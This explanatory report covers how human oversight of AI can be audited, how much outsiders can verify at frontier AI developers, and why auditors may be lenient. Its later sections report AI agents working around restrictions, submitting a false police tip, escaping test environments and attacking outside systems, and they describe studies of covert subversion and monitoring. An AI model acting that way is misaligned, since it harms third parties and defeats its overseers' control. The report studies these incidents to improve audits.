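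Suppose the auditor picks 25 refusal letters at random and finds a proper review behind every one. If the bank fails to carry out the review in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that one letter passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 pass is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, the auditor sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

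The true failure rate could therefore still be about 11%. At a bank that refuses 20,000 loans a year, that would mean more than 2,200 refusals without a proper review.

| Cases checked, with no exceptions | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For larger samples with no exceptions, the upper limit on the exception rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. One exception among 59 cases raises the limit from 5% to about 8%, and the auditor would need 93 cases with only that one exception to bring it back below 5%.

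The formula is valid only if the auditor picked the letters at random from all refusals, so it can't be used if the bank chose them. Even a random sample can miss a concentrated problem. If temporary staff skip most reviews in August, a sample spread over the year may include only a handful of their cases, so the auditor should take a separate sample from any period or team that looks risky.

Planted errors are valuable because a random sample may contain few mistakes for reviewers to catch. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 59 will contain about three wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything without looking would be right about the other 56, so an auditor who repeated the reviews would learn very little about whether that reviewer can catch mistakes. Each planted error, by contrast, tests this directly. If reviewers catch 18 out of 20, the observed detection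 rate is 90%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

### Why the override rate misleads

Many organisations already know how often their reviewers overrule the AI, and may offer that figure as evidence of active oversight. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers override 40. The override rate is 4%, close to the error rate of 5%, and a manager might conclude that reviewers are catching most of the errors. The full results could look like this:

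| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrode the AI | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Reviewer accepted the refusal | 35 | 925 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Reviewers caught 15 of the 50 errors (30%), so the other 35 people were still wrongly refused a loan. They also overturned 25 correct refusals. With human review, the bank therefore made 60 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had followed the AI.

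The reviewers may still be useful. They reduced wrongful refusals from 50 to 35, whereas overriding 40 cases at random would have caught only two errors. The bank might also consider a wrongful refusal worse than a loan it should not have made. But nobody could judge the reviewers' usefulness from the override rate, which would still have been 4% if they had caught 40 errors or none.

A rising override rate is just as ambiguous. The AI may have become worse, the reviewers may have become more careful, or they may have lost confidence in a system that works well. Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs.

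*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, similarly measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. It also records the accuracy of their decisions, which helps because, as with the radiologists and the X-ray tool, agreement means little unless we know when the AI was right.

### What happens when people supervise algorithms

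Several experiments have tested human oversight by planting errors, with discouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, so even they misclassified most of the mammograms with planted errors.

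Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI, into two groups. One group received sound advice from a chatbot on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped, but attending a course is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

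Better AI can also make people less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the Danish job site Jobindex, describes an earlier experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with the help of AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI, and experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. A bank that upgrades its loan model should therefore test its reviewers again, because last year's detection rate may no longer hold.

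*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants a defendant's case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone.

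Behaviour outside the laboratory can change over time. In a 2018 field study in Kentucky, also described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Stevenson found that judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their previous habits. An auditor who observed them only in the first few months would have misjudged how they used the tool. The bank's auditor should compare results from different months, especially if the bank introduced the reviews recently.

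Researchers are still looking for reliable ways to help reviewers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI that they know is usually, but not always, correct. In the first, participants could question the AI freely, in some cases after an intervention meant to help them. The paper concludes that helping such people meaningfully is far from simple. The bank's reviewers are in a similar position, so the bank should test any new aid, such as a panel that explains the AI's reasons, before relying on it.

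### Supervising AI agents

Oversight is harder to define for AI agents. An AI agent processing a loan application might request documents, query a credit bureau, calculate the applicant's income and draft the refusal letter. If it retrieved the wrong person's credit record, the later steps could still look consistent, and a reviewer who saw only the final recommendation would have little chance of noticing the error.

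There is less evidence on this question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that gives a person one output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, finds that most work on oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, and describes a gap between this research and what overseers do in practice. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the bank's staff will match a typical detection rate from the literature.

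The basic procedure still works, but the criterion has to specify which actions need a person's approval and which somebody may check later. DIN's draft distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, and has a clause for cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. Retrospective review might be enough when the loan agent requests a missing payslip, since a mistaken request does little harm. A person should probably approve a refusal letter before the agent sends it. The auditor could put another applicant's credit record among the agent's documents in a test copy of the system, then see whether the supervisor notices before the letter is ready.

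### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can do the job, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer as a safeguard without fixing the algorithm. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

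Green wrote about governments, but banks face similar temptations. Suppose a bank discovers that its model often misjudges the income of self-employed people. Rebuilding the model would take months, so the bank adds a human reviewer and keeps using it. When a customer complains about a wrongful refusal, the bank blames the reviewer, who had six minutes and saw only a score. Without the reviewer, the bank might have had to withdraw the model.

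Instead, Green proposes institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt it. Public review is hard to apply to a private bank, though a regulator could demand the same evidence.

Sterz and colleagues read the research more favourably. They describe the results as mixed and point to studies in which human operators did identify a system's errors. They also see promise in a division of labour in which the AI offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they were limited to these answers.

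The AI Act does not allow a provider to use oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Separate articles require accuracy, robustness and good data, and Article 14 treats oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after the provider has met them. A reviewer may also be the only person who can recognise an unusual case, such as an applicant whose income fell during a serious illness and has since recovered.

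These replies are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not answer Green's objection to requiring oversight without testing it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, carries a similar warning that human involvement under EU law often risks providing only the appearance of oversight. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Green wants evidence before an agency relies on human oversight, and Langer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Sterz paper, want standards informed by research on whether overseers succeed. Green's criticism applies almost completely if the bank has never checked whether its reviewers catch errors, but it is much weaker if the bank can show that they catch most of them.

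### What a convincing oversight file would contain

The file should begin by showing who the reviewers are, how they qualified, and which decisions they can make without asking anyone. The bank should also include every override that a manager later reversed, with the reason. If managers reverse most overrides, the reviewers have little authority in practice, whatever is written in their job descriptions.

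The auditor needs the full distribution of time per case, broken down by reviewer and type of application. An average of six minutes could come from one reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case and another who spends eleven and a half minutes.

An auditor who reports the detection rate on planted errors should also report the number of tests, the kinds of error, the margin of uncertainty, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers overturned, the date and the version of the AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings state the conditions under which they remain valid. For the bank, those conditions might include no new model, no large change in workload and no change in what reviewers see on the screen.

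The last part of the file records what happened after each escalation, a problem that a reviewer passed to somebody more senior. For example, a reviewer might report that the AI has read a self-employed applicant's yearly income as if it covered two years. The file should show who dealt with the report and when, whether the applicant got a new decision, whether the bank corrected the fault, and whether it looked for earlier applicants with the same problem. If the bank has recorded 12 such reports and 12 corrected decisions but no change to the AI, its reviewers are catching errors, but applicants whose cases they miss are still being refused because of a fault the bank knows about.

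## How much can outsiders verify at the companies building the most capable AI?

The bank's auditor could trace refusal letters and plant test errors because the bank gave access to its files. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly not given outsiders such access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues observed that most outside assessments of these companies relied on public information and public products. When a developer allowed more, it was usually under a private contract whose terms few people saw. By the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and some of the terms were public.

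### Why published documents are not enough

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they intend to take, and reports on the risks of their models. Outsiders usually can't tell how much the missing details would change the picture. With Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, however, somebody saw both the public and private versions. The report dealt partly with how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the versions differed. Anthropic told the public that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

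The private version went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but a reader who saw only the public version would have assumed a larger safety margin.

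Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some safety information. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses. Forcing companies to publish everything would therefore create its own risks.

Outsiders also tend to see a model late, because developers use new models internally, often for months, before customers get them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks could arise in this period, for instance if a model tampered with the training of its successor. It points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the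 finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Even an accurate test can give a false impression of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

- **The wrong system.** An auditor finds that the public chatbot is well controlled, while an internal version with wider permissions is riskier.
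- **A changed system.** The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- **An unsafe combination.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that performs many steps.
- **The wrong boundary.** The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without any safeguards.

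### Scorecards and kept promises

The best-known public scorecard is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Its December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

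The Future of Life Institute works from public documents and a questionnaire that it sends to the companies. In its published answers to the July 2025 questionnaire (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI said that the American and British AI safety institutes and independent groups, including METR and Apollo Research, had worked with it on external testing before release. It also said it had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidate for launch. The answer is specific, but a grader who has only the answer can't tell whether the testers had enough time or whether their findings changed the launch plan.

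Studies of whether companies keep their commitments have the same difficulty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises to the US government, using only what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

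A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description would help thieves. Scorecards are good at revealing that a company has no published framework or has dropped a promise from an existing one, and they give companies a reason to disclose more. But they can't show whether staff followed the framework when a launch was running late.

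### Four levels of assurance

Verification requires someone to look inside the company, and readers of the resulting report need to know how thoroughly they looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
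| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning visible and some safety filters switched on or off; an overview of safeguards; an organisation chart; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training; any deliberate concealment |
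| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the inner workings of key systems; removal of all safeguards for testing; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power, decisions and past incidents; full safety documents; interviews across several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
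| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system, process or decision and interview all relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
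| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of data, weights and live systems; several independently chosen audit teams; physical inspections and interviews at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, secret systems without safeguards and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

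At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing, the team found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It could report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. It also checks that the system it examines is the one customers are using.

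AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume the company is not trying to deceive anyone. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, and AAL-4 is for readers who expect cheating. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea for AAL-4 from arms control, and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They regarded AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought that, with large investments, the tools for AAL-3 might be ready in early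 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027.

The levels rate the audit, not the company, so a buyer who reads that a developer "has reached AAL-2" would learn only that auditors examined it fairly closely.

### Outsiders with company laptops

Evaluators gained more access to the companies during 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a fairly light review of an Anthropic risk report from February, in which METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Between mid-February and mid-March, METR also examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

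On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic takes part voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

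METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't block them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell readers about these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

In a separate study, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to examine whether AI was accelerating the company's research (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams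 Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and roughly why, but another expert could not repeat the reasoning. That is a serious limitation when the range is as wide as 1.1 to 2.9, because someone else who saw the same data might weigh it differently.

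A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) declined on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointed out that the need to keep information from competitors does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving everything to the board and, in some cases, a regulator.

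### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months.
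- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, it can set its own priorities.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

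Apollo's assignment most resembles a conventional audit, because it starts from four claims that an outsider can try to disprove. The claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third is especially valuable, because only someone with internal records can check it.

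OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal model, along with selected tests, a large number of transcripts and some safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. The full version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

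Conversations with staff are the most contested part. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if assessors are contacted by an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

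OpenAI is right about the standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point in September about access, reporting and funding. The pilots also clearly improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers needed the company's approval before publishing their work. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce's description alone shows that the pilots do not provide it. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

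### Which level do these arrangements approach?

None of these organisations has claimed an AI Assurance Level for its work, so the following ratings are judgements based on the published terms.

| Arrangement | Subject | Closest level | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | The company's risks, incidents and practices | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 | Access matches that of risk staff, which may not cover the whole company |
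| METR's 11-week study at Anthropic | Whether AI accelerates research | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | One question, and no unrestricted access to internal systems |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour by models | AAL-2 for this subject | Restricted contact with employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run | AAL-2 for this run | Other training runs are outside the first assessment |
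| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of internal tests | AAL-1, with some AAL-2 documents | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | None | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The arrangement between METR and Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3 in its everyday working conditions. A researcher who can talk freely to colleagues and use the same tools has a fair chance of hearing about undocumented problems. AAL-3 would also require full access to every model, several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives unredacted reports, and the authority to examine anything in the company. A promise of good access does not give METR that authority.

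OpenAI's four assessments do not add up to one strong audit. All four focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so none covers the risk of someone stealing OpenAI's weights. AAL-2 also calls for a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. Without one, four favourable reports could give the impression that outsiders had checked the company, when each group had examined only a small part of it.

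### A dispute over talking to evaluators

Formal access is less useful if employees are afraid to use it. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

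The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders do not have the investigation's findings or the messages in question, so they can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about how its staff do so, and an employee could break one while trying to give an evaluator an honest picture. Whichever account is right, other employees at OpenAI now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that, on one account, involved contact with METR. An employee who has noticed a flaw in a safety test may therefore decide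 not to mention it until an assessor asks.

A list of pre-approved employees might help, because those on it would know they may speak, but anyone else who wanted to speak would be more conspicuous. Evaluators could reduce this problem by asking to interview employees chosen at random, so that nobody could infer from an interview who had raised a concern. They could also report how many employees agreed to talk and how many interviews took place without a manager present.

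### What the law requires

The law does little to fill these gaps. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send a state agency regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. As enacted, the law does not require an independent audit, so a company that made little use of outside evaluators would mainly have to disclose that fact.

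SB 53 also protects certain employees from retaliation when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee has clearer protection when reporting a concern to the attorney general than when raising it with a METR researcher working on site.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, try to provoke harmful behaviour and report serious incidents. Developers can do the evaluation themselves. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commits its signatories to independent external evaluations, with exceptions, for example if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The Commission may also evaluate a model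 itself or appoint independent experts to do it, whether or not the company agrees.

Embedded evaluation depends on pledges instead. Anthropic links its programme to a promise by its chief executive and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could later restrict evaluators' access without breaking any of the rules described here.

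### Could anyone have foreseen the false police tip?

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

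The police had marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026. Two controls had failed, since the test environment let a model act on the real world and nobody noticed promptly.

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections would not have revealed either weakness. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but such certificates concern the management system as a whole. A public scorecard could have confirmed that Anthropic published risk reports and hired outside testers. An AAL-1 test of Claude Haiku 4.5 might have shown that the model sometimes works around obstacles, but it would have run in the testers' own environment rather than Anthropic's, where the fault was.

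An AAL-2 audit had a better chance of finding the problem, because the auditors can read about past incidents and interview staff. They could have asked which internal tests had access to the live internet, who reviewed the records, and how soon. But they would probably have missed the problem if they had only sampled transcripts. If a company runs a million test tasks in a year, and the model does something improper on a real website in ten of them, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. An auditor could do much better by searching for every time a model filled in a form on an outside website.

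The most direct check would have resembled the planted errors at the bank. An auditor would have set up a harmless website with a form, then had a scripted agent submit something to it from inside the company's test environment. If the submission went through, the environment was not properly closed. The auditor would then have timed how long someone at the company took to raise the alarm. A successful submission with no alert after 14 days, for example, would have exposed both weaknesses before a real police force was involved. METR recently did something similar in a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring and has provisionally agreed to do another.

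There was also a public warning, but it came too late to prevent the tip. On 3 August, Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* that Anthropic's agents had broken out of their isolated test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems. An evaluator with employee-like access could have asked that week whether anyone had searched the records of all the other tests, and kept asking until somebody did. METR's six researchers received that access in October.

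## Can the auditors themselves be trusted?

An auditor's access to a company is useful to outsiders only if the auditor reports what it finds. Most auditors have a financial reason to be lenient, because the organisation they examine chooses them and pays their fee. For example, if the accounting firm that examined the X-ray vendor's release controls had reported that managers often overrode them, the vendor could have hired another firm the following year. Over time, auditors known to be strict may lose clients to more lenient ones.

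An auditor can be biased without meaning to deceive anyone. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to remain impartial. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

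The problem would be smaller if buyers read the reports carefully, since an implausible report would not help the vendor win business. But many buyers only need to record that a report exists. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2, the accountants' report on a service provider's controls, has become a "checkbox exercise". A buyer who never opens the report can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, so the vendor may as well choose whichever is cheaper and less trouble.

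### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, each factory hired a private firm to measure its air and water pollution. The firm visited in three seasons and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report.

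Factories could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave most of them only a formal review.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the factories in the new system, which made four changes:

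- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

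Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories in the old system. The results for all pollutants were approximately as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The pattern of readings in the old system also suggests that auditors made up numbers. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who had not measured anything would have reason to report a number in this range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

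Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. Because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the overall difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

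Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This was because factories slightly over the limit risked little from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

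The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Two findings offer clues, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

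### The allegations against Delve

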